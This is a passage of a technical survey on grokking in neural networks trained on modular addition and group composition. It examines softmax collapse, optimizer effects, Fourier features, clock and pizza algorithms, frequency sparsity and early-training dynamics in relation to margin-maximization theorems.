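In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named the problem softmax collapse and argued that it can end the margin maximization described by Lyu and Li. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Networks trained on 40 percent of the pairs never improved on new pairs. With more data, accuracy on new pairs rose until the collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. Deliberately setting the gradients of the correct logits to zero stopped progress in much the same way, which is good evidence that the rounding was the cause.

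Networks reach this point because training keeps scaling up the logits. Prieto and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 between the weight updates in the output layers and the direction that scales the logits. Weight decay counteracts this scaling, and they give this as the reason weight decay so reliably produces grokking.

They proposed two remedies besides higher precision:

- StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that equals x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. With this change, networks generalized without weight decay, even with 40 percent of the pairs.
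- ⊥Grad removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so training cannot lower the loss just by lengthening them. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained this way answered all new pairs correctly within 400 steps.

StableMax gives the loss a polynomial tail, and Nacson and colleagues showed that losses with such tails do not lead linear classifiers to the maximum margin. So although StableMax lets training continue, the usual argument that training approaches the maximum margin no longer applies. Networks trained with StableMax still do well on new pairs, which is some evidence that generalization does not require the conditions of that argument.

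Barron and colleagues fixed the rounding without changing the loss, by rearranging the formula to avoid adding 1 to e^(−m) before taking the logarithm. When a two-layer network was trained on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the loss spiked with the standard formula, and accuracy on new pairs fell from 61 to 23 percent. With the new formula, accuracy rose to 85 percent. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also traces such spikes to rounding, and removes them by calculating only the logits and the loss in 64-bit numbers.

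Rounding probably doesn't limit the runs in the theorems' own setting. At the global minimizers calculated above for their penalties, the smallest leads are between 5.5 and 14, too low for 32-bit rounding to cause a collapse.

### How small must the weight decay be?

Barron and colleagues also found that AdamW, with weight decay, stops increasing m at a predictable value. To prevent division by zero, AdamW adds a small constant ε to the gradient size by which it divides each weight's step. When the weights stop moving, each weight θ with gradient g satisfies

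g/(|g| + ε) + λθ = 0.

If g is much smaller than ε, this becomes g ≈ −ελθ, which is the condition for a minimum under an ordinary L2 penalty of strength ελ. Since the gradient shrinks like e^(−m), m should stop near log(1/ε), or 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. In runs on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1, m stopped at 17.9. With ε = 10⁻¹⁶, the predicted and measured values were both 36.8. A weight decay of 1 in AdamW can therefore be a very weak penalty late in training, so comparing it directly with the 10⁻⁴ that Morwani and colleagues used would be misleading.

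The theorem of Wei and colleagues guarantees the maximum margin as λ goes to zero but gives no rate. Their comparison of two networks can supply one. Suppose the penalty is λ times the ν-th power of the norm, and there are n examples and l possible answers. At its best scale, a maximum-margin network has a penalized loss of at most

(λ/γ*)(1 + log((l − 1)γ*/λ)).

The minimizer's regularized loss cannot be higher than that of a suitably scaled maximum-margin network. This puts an upper limit on the minimizer's norm. It also limits the cross-entropy on its worst example, which puts a lower limit on its margin. Together, these limits show that for very small λ, the relative shortfall in the normalized margin is at most about log(n(l − 1))/log(γ*/λ). This bound shrinks roughly as 1/log(1/λ), just as the shortfall without weight decay shrinks as 1/log t, where t is training time.

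For addition modulo 71, this argument guarantees a margin of at least half of γ* when λ is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, and at least 90 percent of γ* when λ is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴. On the full table, a much larger λ is enough, because the global minimizer already has the maximum margin at λ = 10⁻⁴.

For multiplication in S3, however, the minimizer's margin does depend on log(1/λ). Its two leads differ by a fixed amount, which matters less only as both leads grow, and they grow like log(1/λ). At the experiment's λ of 10⁻⁷, the margin is 98 percent of γ*. Reaching 99 percent would require a λ of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, and reaching 99.9 percent would require about 10⁻¹¹⁹. For tasks with less symmetry than modular addition, practical training may come close to the maximum margin but should not be expected to reach it.

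### Features can change while the loss stays flat

All these rates apply to networks whose loss approaches zero or a minimum. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether a network can keep learning useful features while its cross-entropy hardly changes. They trained 20 ReLU networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, on 80 percent of the table for p = 31. They chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000 before drawing the random starting weights and training sets.

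Throughout this period, the network in each of the 20 runs got every training pair right, and its cross-entropy stayed within 8 percent of its minimum, about 1.5. Meanwhile, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4 percent. If all the leads on the training pairs were equal, a cross-entropy of 1.5 would correspond to a lead of only about 2. The networks therefore learned to answer new pairs while still far from the confident predictions assumed in the theory of margin maximization without weight decay.

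Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured the features by the share of the hidden layer's variation that depends only on a + b. This share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. It is only 0.4 even in the maximum-margin network with squares, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the training pairs at various times, without installing it in the network. It reached 90 percent accuracy on new pairs by update 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The hidden layer therefore had useful features before the network made full use of them.

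The training method makes such a plateau possible. For the hidden layer, it treats the gradient as a matrix, moves the weights equally along each of the matrix's independent directions and scales the step to a fixed length. For the output layer, it divides the gradient by its length. The weights therefore keep moving no matter how small the gradient becomes, and weight decay balances this movement.

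The time scale roughly matches that of Lyu and colleagues. The hidden weights started at 24 times a standard scale, and weight decay alone would shrink them to that scale in about 7,100 updates. The networks reached 90 percent accuracy on new pairs between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The theorems of Lyu and colleagues do not cover these updates.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that a flat loss and learning can coexist, in two theorems about one-hidden-layer ReLU networks:

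- For any prime p of at least 101 and a specially chosen training set of almost half the table, accuracy on new pairs rises from zero to 100 percent while the cross-entropy stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss of a uniform guess. The share of variation that depends on a + b grows by more than 0.0998.
- For large p and a random 80 percent of the table, the cross-entropy can stay within 5 percent of any chosen positive level, however low, while accuracy on new pairs rises from zero to nearly 100 percent.

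Both theorems apply only to very large networks whose training starts from specially constructed weights. At p = 101, the first theorem requires more than 515,000 hidden neurons. Neither theorem shows that training from random weights would reach the region where its result holds.

The results also depend on p, the number of hidden layers and the update rule. Under a stricter joint test of the loss, the features and the accuracy, one-hidden-layer networks passed in 9 of 10 runs at p = 23, in 4 of 10 at p = 31 and in none at p = 47, 61 or 101. Networks with three to five hidden layers passed in 117 of 120 runs at p = 31. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced the hidden-layer update in these deeper networks with an ordinary gradient scaled to a fixed length, the networks still learned to answer new pairs, but their loss kept falling while they learned.

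## Do the predictions hold for networks trained in the usual ways?

The theorem on modular addition assumes neurons that square their input, a penalty on the L2,3 norm and training on the full addition table. Researchers usually train with ReLU, an L2 penalty or AdamW, and only part of the table. In most of these networks, each neuron still has one dominant frequency. However, ReLU networks do not keep the exact cosine shape, and transformers use only a few of the available frequencies.

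### ReLU neurons have flattened waves

Morwani and colleagues changed the activation and the penalty together. They trained 500 ReLU neurons on the full table for p = 71, with an ordinary L2 penalty of 10⁻⁴ and the same rising learning rates as before. The neurons again spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, but each had only about 90 percent of its input power at its main frequency.

Margin maximization would also predict the even spread here. For ReLU networks without bias terms, the L2 norm has the same role as the L2,3 norm for networks with square activations, so a network can divide its norm among equally good neurons without reducing its margin. Shifting either input, or multiplying all the numbers by a common factor, turns one best neuron into another. A network with a copy of a best neuron for every combination of shifts and factor gives the correct answer the same lead over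 every wrong answer on every input, so it forms a certificate pair with the equal weighting. This network needs p²(p − 1) neurons, far more than 500, but a smaller one may come close.

We can also work out the shape of the best neuron. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. If the entries of w add up to zero, the first half drops out of the average lead, which is then proportional to the average of

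|u_a + v_b| · w_(a+b) over all pairs (a, b).

Suppose p is large, u and v have the same shape, and the negative half of each wave mirrors the positive half. Maximizing the average then gives an input wave that is flat for 66° on either side of its crest, falls to the opposite value over the next 48°, and is flat again. The table below compares it with two simpler waves, each with the best output list for that input.

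| Input wave | Power at the main frequency | Average lead, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 100% | 92% |
| Flattened wave | 92% | 100% |
| Square wave | 81% | 96% |

The calculated 92 percent is close to the measured 90 percent. Most of the remaining power in the flattened wave is at three times the main frequency. The output list is much closer to a cosine, with 99 percent of its power at one frequency. So the extra frequencies in the ReLU run don't necessarily mean that training was incomplete, since a maximum-margin ReLU network would have them too.

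*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) directly examines the shape of the weights in networks of 256 ReLU neurons, trained with AdamW on 30 percent of the table for p = 97, using 15 random seeds. Most neurons had input weights close to a square wave, with intermediate values only near the points where the wave changes sign. Their dominant frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48, and the phases of the two input waves added up to the phase of the output wave. The remaining neurons had no clear frequency, but deleting them changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

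Swaroop also built networks by hand, with random phases that satisfied this condition, to see which shape works best. With 128 neurons, their accuracy was as follows:

| Input and output waves | ReLU | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, cosine | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| Square, cosine | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| Square, square | 65.1% | 94.1% |

The best input shape thus depends on the activation. Square waves are more accurate with ReLU, and cosines are more accurate with the squaring activation, although every combination exceeds 99.8 percent with 512 neurons. These figures measure accuracy, not margin. AdamW also doesn't minimize an L2 penalty, so the resemblance between Swaroop's waves and the flattened wave is only a rough test of the calculation. Still, the accuracies and the resemblance both support the view that the theorem's pure cosine comes from the squaring activation, while the single dominant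 frequency is more general.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can use the same frequencies but combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer ReLU transformer on addition modulo p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which combines information from different positions using weights that depend on the input, while the other had constant attention weights. Both usually placed each number a on circles, at the angle 2πka/p for each frequency k.

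The transformer with ordinary attention used the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which adds the angles of the two numbers as if turning a clock hand. For each frequency, it gives answer c the logit

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

It requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do. With constant attention, the network can only average the two points before it applies ReLU. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies on a line through the center, and this line is the same for all pairs with the same sum. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which slice of a pizza it falls in. The logit in this "pizza" algorithm is

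|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the center, so all the logits are small. At p = 59, the factor is 0.027 for the pairs closest to opposite, compared with 1 when a = b.

Zhong and colleagues tested this account by keeping one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and comparing the logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained 75 percent. A single circle gave the right answer on 32.8 percent of inputs. Using three circles together raised this to 91.4 percent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With ordinary attention, three circles were enough to give the right answer on 100 percent of inputs.

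The clock is closer than the pizza to the maximum-margin solution for squares, in which every input has the same lead. The pizza's leads are unequal because its architecture is restricted. With constant attention and one embedding for both numbers, every neuron has the same input list for a as for b. The network that Morwani and colleagues analyze has separate lists, u and v, so neurons with different phase offsets between u and v can compensate for one another.

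The architecture only partly determines the algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width and the strength of attention, they found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Fourier features on circles are common in trained transformers, but some of the networks in this study used neither algorithm and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Transformers use few frequencies

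The full set of frequencies is the prediction that fails most clearly in transformers. Besides the run with five of 56 frequencies, Nanda and colleagues repeated their experiment with four other random seeds. These networks used three or four frequencies each, and the sets had little in common. The same study includes many variations:

| Change to the experiment | Number of runs | Frequencies used |
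|---|---|---|
| 40 to 90 percent of the table | 6 | 2 to 5 |
| Two layers instead of one | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| p = 53 | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Dropout instead of weight decay | 6 | 5 to 9 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Nanda and colleagues suggest that networks trained this way need more redundancy, which could explain the larger number of frequencies.

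The variation between seeds is compatible with the theorem, because the symmetry of the addition table makes each frequency equally likely to appear. This symmetry does not determine how many frequencies a network uses or which ones appear together. For other groups, the representations also vary between seeds, but symmetry does not make them all equally likely.

A network needs more than one frequency to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. At p = 113, a cosine of frequency 14 peaks at 1 on the correct answer but still equals 0.998 at the wrong answer eight steps away. A cosine of frequency 35 equals −0.990 at that wrong answer, so adding the two cosines clearly separates it from the correct one. A few well-spaced frequencies can do this for all wrong answers. According to Huang and Li, McCracken and colleagues showed in 2025 that both transformers and simpler networks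 can add with a number of frequencies that grows only as log p. The runs by Nanda and colleagues cover too narrow a range to confirm this rate, because log p only rises from 4.0 to 4.7 between p = 53 and p = 113.

### The L2 norm can favor a small set

The theorem's full set depends on the L2,3 norm. With the same squaring activation, the L2 norm favors using few neurons. This is because an optimal neuron's contribution to the average lead grows with the cube of its length, so a neuron that contributes x increases the cubed L2,3 norm in proportion to x, but the squared L2 norm in proportion to x^(2/3).

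This makes an additional frequency expensive, because each frequency needs several neurons to cancel the unwanted waves. Consider networks that use k frequencies, with eight equal neurons for each. Their lead over a wrong answer d steps from the correct one is proportional to

Σ (1 − cos(2πfd/p)), summed over the frequencies f in use.

Let the gap be the smallest value of this sum over all d from 1 to p − 1. Then

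- the normalized L2,3 margin is proportional to gap/k;
- the normalized L2 margin is proportional to gap/k^1.5.

Both margins contain a factor of 1/k because the frequencies share the budget. The L2 margin has a further factor of 1/√k because the network has more neurons.

With all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the gap is p/2. The ratio gap/k is then slightly above 1, the highest possible value, while gap/k^1.5 shrinks like √(2/p) as p grows. If we instead choose slightly more than 8 log(p/2) frequencies at random (natural log), Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random quantities, shows that gap/k is at least ½ with positive probability. So some set of that size has an L2 margin that shrinks only like 1/√(log p), which is larger than the full set's margin for large enough p.

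The set of frequencies cannot be much smaller than this. By Dirichlet's approximation theorem, any k frequencies have some d at which every cosine is within about 2π²p^(−2/k) of 1. If k grows more slowly than log p, this distance goes to zero, and so does the gap. The best number of frequencies under the L2 norm therefore grows in proportion to log p among networks of this form.

At p = 113, we can compare the full set of frequencies with those that Nanda and colleagues found in their five runs. The table shows the margin of a network with square activations for each set, again with eight equal neurons per frequency.

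| Frequencies | L2,3 margin, relative to all 56 | L2 margin, relative to all 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 48% | 160% |
| 31, 45, 49, 52 | 38% | 141% |
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | 34% | 127% |
| 17, 32, 42, 51 | 31% | 116% |
| 40, 44, 53 | 18% | 78% |

Under the L2,3 norm, all five sets have margins far below the maximum. Under the L2 norm, four of them have larger margins than the full set, so using few frequencies may be a result of margin maximization under a norm other than L2,3.

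This calculation fits the sparse solutions but does not prove what causes them. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues differ from the networks in the calculation in both architecture and optimizer. They also use more neurons than the calculation would suggest. In the main run, 433 neurons each followed one of five frequencies, about 87 per frequency, whereas an L2 penalty on separate quadratic neurons would favor as few neurons as possible. Any process that keeps the right answer well separated from the wrong ones while using few frequencies would also end up with on the order of log p frequencies, whether or not it maximizes a margin.

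A modified version of the argument might account for the number of neurons. In a transformer, all neurons share one embedding, and the signal for a frequency passes through several weight matrices, so its strength is a product of more than two factors. The L2 penalty then grows more slowly than the strength, which favors concentrating the signal in a few frequencies even if many neurons carry each one. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the signal is a product of only two factors, and the penalty has no such effect. This would explain why the ReLU networks of Morwani and colleagues and of Swaroop used nearly all frequencies while transformers used few. To test the norm's role directly, one could repeat the run with squares on the full table for a large p, replacing only the L2,3 penalty with an L2 penalty, and compare the contributions of the frequencies.

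### Other activations and optimizers

In Huang and Li's runs with the Muon optimizer, moderate weight decay raised the normalized margins of both sine and ReLU networks. They divided the ReLU margin by the spectral norm of the output weights times the Euclidean norm of the input weights. They divided the sine margin by the largest sum of absolute output weights for any one answer, which does not include the input weights. The two normalized margins are therefore not comparable with each other or with γ*.

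Their theory also shows that a network with sine activations doesn't need a full set of frequencies to be accurate, because two sine neurons of one frequency can add any fixed number of inputs without error. For ReLU, Huang and Li constructed an explicit solution to prove that a wide network can reach a certain margin. The networks they trained had much larger margins at smaller widths, so the margin of a hand-built solution can be far below what training achieves.

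The choice of optimizer can also change how many neurons take part without changing the use of Fourier features. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60 percent of the table for p = 31. They used Adam and added the gradient of an L2 penalty to the gradient of the loss. To count the neurons in use, they took the length a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed

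(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²,

which equals 256 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if only one is not zero. In the first hidden layer the result was about 154. They then trained again with one change, which was to rescale the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights so that all neurons in that layer had gradients of the same size. The effective number of neurons rose to about 254.

Both kinds of network still added with waves. Their training loss, weight norm and average lead differed by at most a few percent, and mean accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. The margin in the theorems is the smallest lead, which Sager and colleagues did not report. Still, the results suggest that networks with similar margins and norms can differ considerably in how they divide their computation among neurons. Theorem 7 also allows such differences for squares.

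Sager and colleagues traced the difference to the balance between the gradient of the loss and weight decay in each neuron's update. If the gradient is small compared with the decay, the neuron's weights shrink until it has almost no effect. Rescaling the decay separately for each neuron, without changing the gradient of the loss, had the same effect as equalizing the gradients. When they replaced Adam with eight other optimizers, seven of them, including Muon, left the computation concentrated in 47 to 61 percent of the layer. The eighth, Nero, normalizes each neuron's gradient separately and spread the computation over nearly the whole layer. The effective number of neurons varied little between random seeds, unlike the frequencies learned by the transformers of Nanda and colleagues.

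Sager and colleagues tried two training rules that did not produce a general solution. Feedback alignment sends the error backward through fixed random weights instead of computing the true gradient. The other rule keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Networks trained with either rule fitted all the training pairs, but their accuracy on new pairs was still near zero after 15,000 passes through the data. The result for signs is more surprising because, in linear classifiers, this rule favors a large L∞ margin, which Mohamadi and colleagues connect with good performance on new pairs. These networks may not have come close to a large L∞ margin in that time, but Sager and colleagues did not measure the margin.

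## Is the margin the cause, or do the features form earlier for another reason?

Neurons with a single frequency also appear in networks trained with AdamW, Muon or squared error, although nobody has shown that any of these methods maximizes the L2,3 margin. Several researchers have looked for an explanation at the start of training, before the network has fitted any examples. They find that each neuron already moves toward a single frequency while all the logits are close to zero. If so, the single frequencies do not depend on the margin, although the margin may still explain how the neurons combine.

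### What training rewards while the logits are small

When all logits are near zero, softmax gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is then approximately log p plus the average logit, so the cross-entropy on one input is approximately

log p − (correct logit − average logit).

The difference in brackets is (p − 1)/p times the average lead of the correct answer over the wrong ones. At this stage, lowering the loss means raising this average lead, and all inputs and wrong answers count equally. The worst examples dominate the gradient only later, when the logits have grown.

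The best single neuron in the proof by Morwani et al. maximizes this same average lead. He et al. point out this equivalence and see it as the link between the margin theorem and the features of trained networks. A network's average lead is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so each neuron can raise its own contribution independently of the others.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* calls this contribution the neuron's energy. For modular addition, it is proportional to the sum of triple products from the margin proof, with one term for each frequency. For a general group, the Fourier coefficients of each list are d-by-d matrices, one for each irreducible representation R of dimension d, and the energy is

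Σ d · trace(ŵ(R)* v̂(R) û(R)), summed over the non-trivial representations,

where the star means exchanging rows and columns and taking complex conjugates.

### How one frequency wins

The wave of frequency k in u grows at a rate proportional to the product of the waves of the same frequency in v and w, and the same holds for the other two lists. Suppose the phases already add up and all three waves have the same height h. Then h grows at a rate proportional to h², so a wave twice as high grows four times as fast. The table shows two frequencies in one neuron, one of which starts 10 percent higher.

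| Growth of the higher wave since the start | Its height relative to the other wave |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2 |
| 100-fold | 11 |
| 1,000-fold | 101 |

The starting phases also matter. If they are far from adding up, the waves shrink at first and grow only after the phases have turned toward alignment. For a network that uses the same input list for both numbers, He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same height, the one whose phases start closest to alignment wins with high probability for large p. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that if the phases start aligned, the highest wave wins. With random starting weights, both height and phase vary. In the runs that He and colleagues show, the winner typically started with a fairly high wave and nearly aligned phases. They compare this to a lottery because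 the starting weights decide the outcome.

The main theorem on groups is more general. It shows that a neuron with random starting weights ends, with probability 1, with a single non-trivial representation (together with its complex conjugate) and with the rank-one form described earlier. It makes three assumptions:

- Training covers the full table.
- The lists u, v and w each keep length 1, and a separate scale factor for the neuron stays fixed at a small value, so only the directions of the lists change.
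- The small-logit approximation replaces the true loss.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. For any fixed training time, the weights under the true loss stay close to the approximate path if the scale factor is small enough. But this guarantee weakens exponentially with time, while the theorem describes the limit of infinite training. The theorem therefore shows that a network can come as close as desired to single-frequency neurons while its logits are small, but not that it stays close to them afterward.

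The proof covers every point at which a neuron could stop changing. A neuron that mixes several frequencies can be stationary, but some small change to it raises the energy, so it is at a strict saddle. Training from random starting weights converges to such a point with probability zero. The lookup table that is a KKT point has neurons at these saddles, since they contain every frequency equally and their phases add up. The early dynamics therefore rule out this lookup table, at least under these assumptions, whereas convergence to a KKT point does not.

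In the second stage of this theory, the directions of the lists stay fixed and one common scale factor grows. If the network already ranks the correct answer first on every input, its loss falls to zero at least as fast as 1/t. This scaling does not change the normalized margin, so in this theory a network can reach perfect accuracy and vanishing loss without increasing it.

### How far the early account extends

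Some of the evidence comes from settings that these theorems do not cover. He et al. replaced the activation in their trained ReLU network for p = 23 without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4 percent, which is chance, with a linear or cubic activation. This suggests that the network relies on the part of ReLU that ignores the sign of its input, and that the quadratic activation captures much of that part.

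They also initialized ReLU neurons with a single frequency and found that small waves at three and five times that frequency appeared in the input weights. The flattened waves in ReLU networks therefore fit the early-formation explanation as well as the margin explanation.

When He and colleagues trained on 75 percent of the table with strong weight decay, each neuron already had one dominant frequency at the end of the memorization phase, around step 2,200. Minimizing the loss had selected these frequencies. Weight decay then removed the remaining traces of other frequencies while accuracy on new pairs rose.

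The theory assumes that logits are small from the start, so it does not apply directly to networks that begin with very large weights. In those networks, Lyu and colleagues found a long kernel phase before the features change. The theory also does not explain why transformers use so few frequencies. If the frequencies of hundreds of neurons were independent, almost every frequency would appear in some neurons. In a transformer, however, all neurons share one embedding, so their frequencies cannot be independent.

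### Larger representations win more often

In groups such as S4, the two accounts seem at first to predict different representations. The highest energy a neuron can reach with a real representation of dimension d is proportional to 1/√d, as in the margin proof. If every neuron converged to the representation with the highest attainable energy, they would all learn the one-dimensional sign representation.

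*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports the opposite for a wide network trained on S4, whose neurons learned the larger representations more often. It proposes that this happens because a representation of dimension d accounts for d² of the coordinates of a list of weights, so larger representations start with more weight. The next table compares the attainable energy with two other quantities calculated from the dimensions.

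| Dimension of the representation in S4 | Attainable energy, relative to sign | Share of the starting weight | Share of the budget at the maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sign) | 100% | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 71% | 17% | 15% |
| 3 (first) | 58% | 39% | 41% |
| 3 (second) | 58% | 39% | 41% |

The third column divides the squared length of a random list among the non-trivial representations, in proportion to d². The last column comes from the margin theorem and is proportional to d^2.5. A representation's starting share is not the probability that a neuron ends up learning it, and the study gives no formula for that probability. But the two columns are nearly the same, so counting neurons is a poor way to tell the accounts apart. Morwani and colleagues found more neurons for the larger representations, but the starting weights alone could have produced that result.

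Early selection may also explain the puzzling neuron counts in the run on S5. The global minimizer may have no neurons for the representation of dimension 6, but some neurons may have settled on that representation early and not yet shrunk to zero when training stopped.

### One frequency after another

A related theory covers squared error. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes two-layer networks whose training starts from weights close to zero. Their loss curves look like a staircase, with long flat stretches separated by sudden drops. The theory divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones. Two steps alternate:

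1. Each dormant neuron turns toward the direction in which its output best matches what the active neurons still get wrong. This match is its utility.
2. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together to minimize the loss, and the remaining error defines a new utility for the others.

For modular addition with one-hot inputs, the highest initial utility of a neuron of length 1 is √(2/(27p³)). This is (p − 1)/p times the maximum margin γ*, although neither the squared error nor the derivation involves a margin.

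One-hot vectors contain every frequency with equal strength, so the theory gives no reason for one frequency to be learned before another. To create an order, the study replaced the one-hot vector with one whose frequencies had different strengths. The network then learned the strongest frequency first. With p = 20, 18 neurons and three frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the loss dropped once for each frequency, at nearly the times predicted by a simulation of the theory. The theory makes the simplifying assumption that all neurons of a frequency become active together, and it has not yet been proved in general to match gradient flow.

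Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended this approach to products of k group elements. With one-hot inputs and real representations, the best utility for a representation of dimension d is proportional to 1/d^((k−1)/2), so the theory predicts that networks learn smaller representations first. The one-dimensional sign representation has only 1.7 times the utility of a three-dimensional representation when there are two inputs, but nine times when there are five. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that experimenters had trouble detecting this order because the effect is small for two inputs.

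This need not conflict with the finding that larger representations are more common, because that finding concerns how many neurons learn each representation, while this one concerns the order in which representations start to lower the loss. Few neurons may learn the sign representation, yet those few can grow fastest. The theory of Marchetti and colleagues also assumes squared error and vanishing initial weights, whereas the S4 result comes from neurons of fixed length trained with cross-entropy.

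Squared error also forces neurons to cooperate. *Alternating Gradient Flows* shows that when the neurons of one frequency reach their lowest possible loss, their unwanted waves cancel completely. For sums of more than two numbers, Marchetti and colleagues derive how many neurons are enough for an exact solution of this kind:

| Numbers to add | Neurons per frequency for an exact solution under squared error | Neurons per frequency in the margin theorem of Li and colleagues |
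|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 40 | 128 |
| 5 | 96 | 512 |

Both columns give widths that are sufficient. In 2,205 training runs with different moduli, widths and numbers of inputs, the width at which networks almost perfectly learned the task followed the scaling in the middle column.

Tian's algebraic theory of 2024 also uses squared error and explains the same pattern through sums over all neurons. Write z for the complex Fourier coefficients of a neuron's weights, and let ρ(k₁, k₂, k) be the sum over neurons of the product of an input coefficient at frequency k₁, another at k₂ and the output coefficient at k. According to He and colleagues, Tian gives a heuristic argument that in a very wide network each sum follows

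dρ/dt = 2ζ(1 − ρ) if k₁ = k₂ = k, and dρ/dt = −2ζρ otherwise,

where ζ stays at a constant order of magnitude during training. Sums with matching frequencies approach 1 and all others approach 0. Neurons with one frequency and aligned phases satisfy the pattern, but the sums could also vanish by cancellation between neurons. The argument drops some terms of the loss and assumes symmetric Gaussian starting weights.

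Tian (2025) divides grokking into three stages: the output layer fits fixed random features, then neurons learn features independently, and finally the neurons interact. In the last stage, the gradient concentrates on features the network still lacks. This suggests that which features neurons learn and how those features are coordinated may have different causes.

### The same features without a neural network

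Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, found related features in a method that has no neurons and does not train weights by gradient descent. Their recursive feature machine repeatedly fits a kernel method to the training examples, measures how strongly the fitted function responds to changes in each input direction, and rescales the inputs so that the directions with strong responses count more in the next fit.

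On modular arithmetic, the machine fits its training examples perfectly from the first round, but its accuracy on new pairs starts near zero and rises to 100 percent over later rounds. Meanwhile, the matrix that rescales the inputs develops blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. Such blocks decompose naturally into Fourier waves, because shifting a wave changes only its phase. Mallinar and colleagues also give theoretical evidence that the machine uses these features to add with Fourier transforms.

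This result shows that Fourier structure does not require the L2,3 margin, which is not defined for a model without neurons. It does not rule out every similar principle, because a kernel method that fits its examples exactly chooses the smallest-norm function that fits them, which is closely related to maximizing a margin. The symmetry of the addition table may be the common factor. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* cites earlier work by Marchetti and others showing that a network's invariance under a group can force its weights to form the group's Fourier transform.

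### False peaks at 2a and 2b

The accounts agree on the form of a neuron, so a test has to look at how neurons combine. In a maximum-margin network, all wrong answers tie. He and colleagues analyze wide networks with squares that use one input list for both numbers, so that u = v in every neuron. If the frequencies are evenly spread and the phases within each frequency are random, then, up to a constant and a common factor, the logits are

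- 2 for the answer a + b,
- 1 for the answer 2a,
- 1 for the answer 2b,
- 0 for every other answer.

The false peaks at 2a and 2b come from the squared terms u_a² and u_b². In a neuron with three cosines of height 1 and phases φ, φ and 2φ, the term 2u_a u_b w_c contains ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The term u_a² w_c contains ¼cos(2πk(2a − c)/p), and u_b² w_c contains the same with b. The phase φ cancels in all three, so averaging over random phases removes the other unwanted waves but not these. The coefficients ¼ and ½ therefore survive the averaging, and the false peaks are always half as high as the true one.

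When a = b, the three peaks coincide and the correct answer gets a logit of 4. For p = 5, the logits of the answers 0 to 4 compare as follows when both networks have the same L2,3 norm, which counts the shared list once for each input.

| Input | Network with u = v | Maximum-margin network |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), correct answer 2 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| (3, 3), correct answer 1 | 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 |

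A lead of 2 in this table corresponds to γ*. The smallest lead in the network with u = v is 1, so in the limit of large width its normalized margin is exactly half of γ*. This holds for every odd prime p. The average lead in both networks is γ*, because all their neurons have the optimal form. In the network with u = v, the lead is too large on the p inputs with a = b, and on all other inputs the lead over two wrong answers is too small.

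Different phases or neuron lengths cannot fix this. When every neuron has one frequency and u = v, the best possible phases and heights give an average lead of γ*/2 over the wrong answers 2a and 2b on inputs with a ≠ b. The margin can't be larger than this average.

Morwani and colleagues, however, use separate lists u and v. If the phases of the two lists are independent, the wave in 2a − c keeps the phase difference θ_u − θ_v and averages to zero. The wave in 2b − c also averages to zero, so the false peaks disappear. With equal neuron lengths and evenly spread frequencies, the wide network reaches the full γ*. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives the formula with false peaks when it discusses networks with separate lists, but its derivation assumes that the lists are the same.

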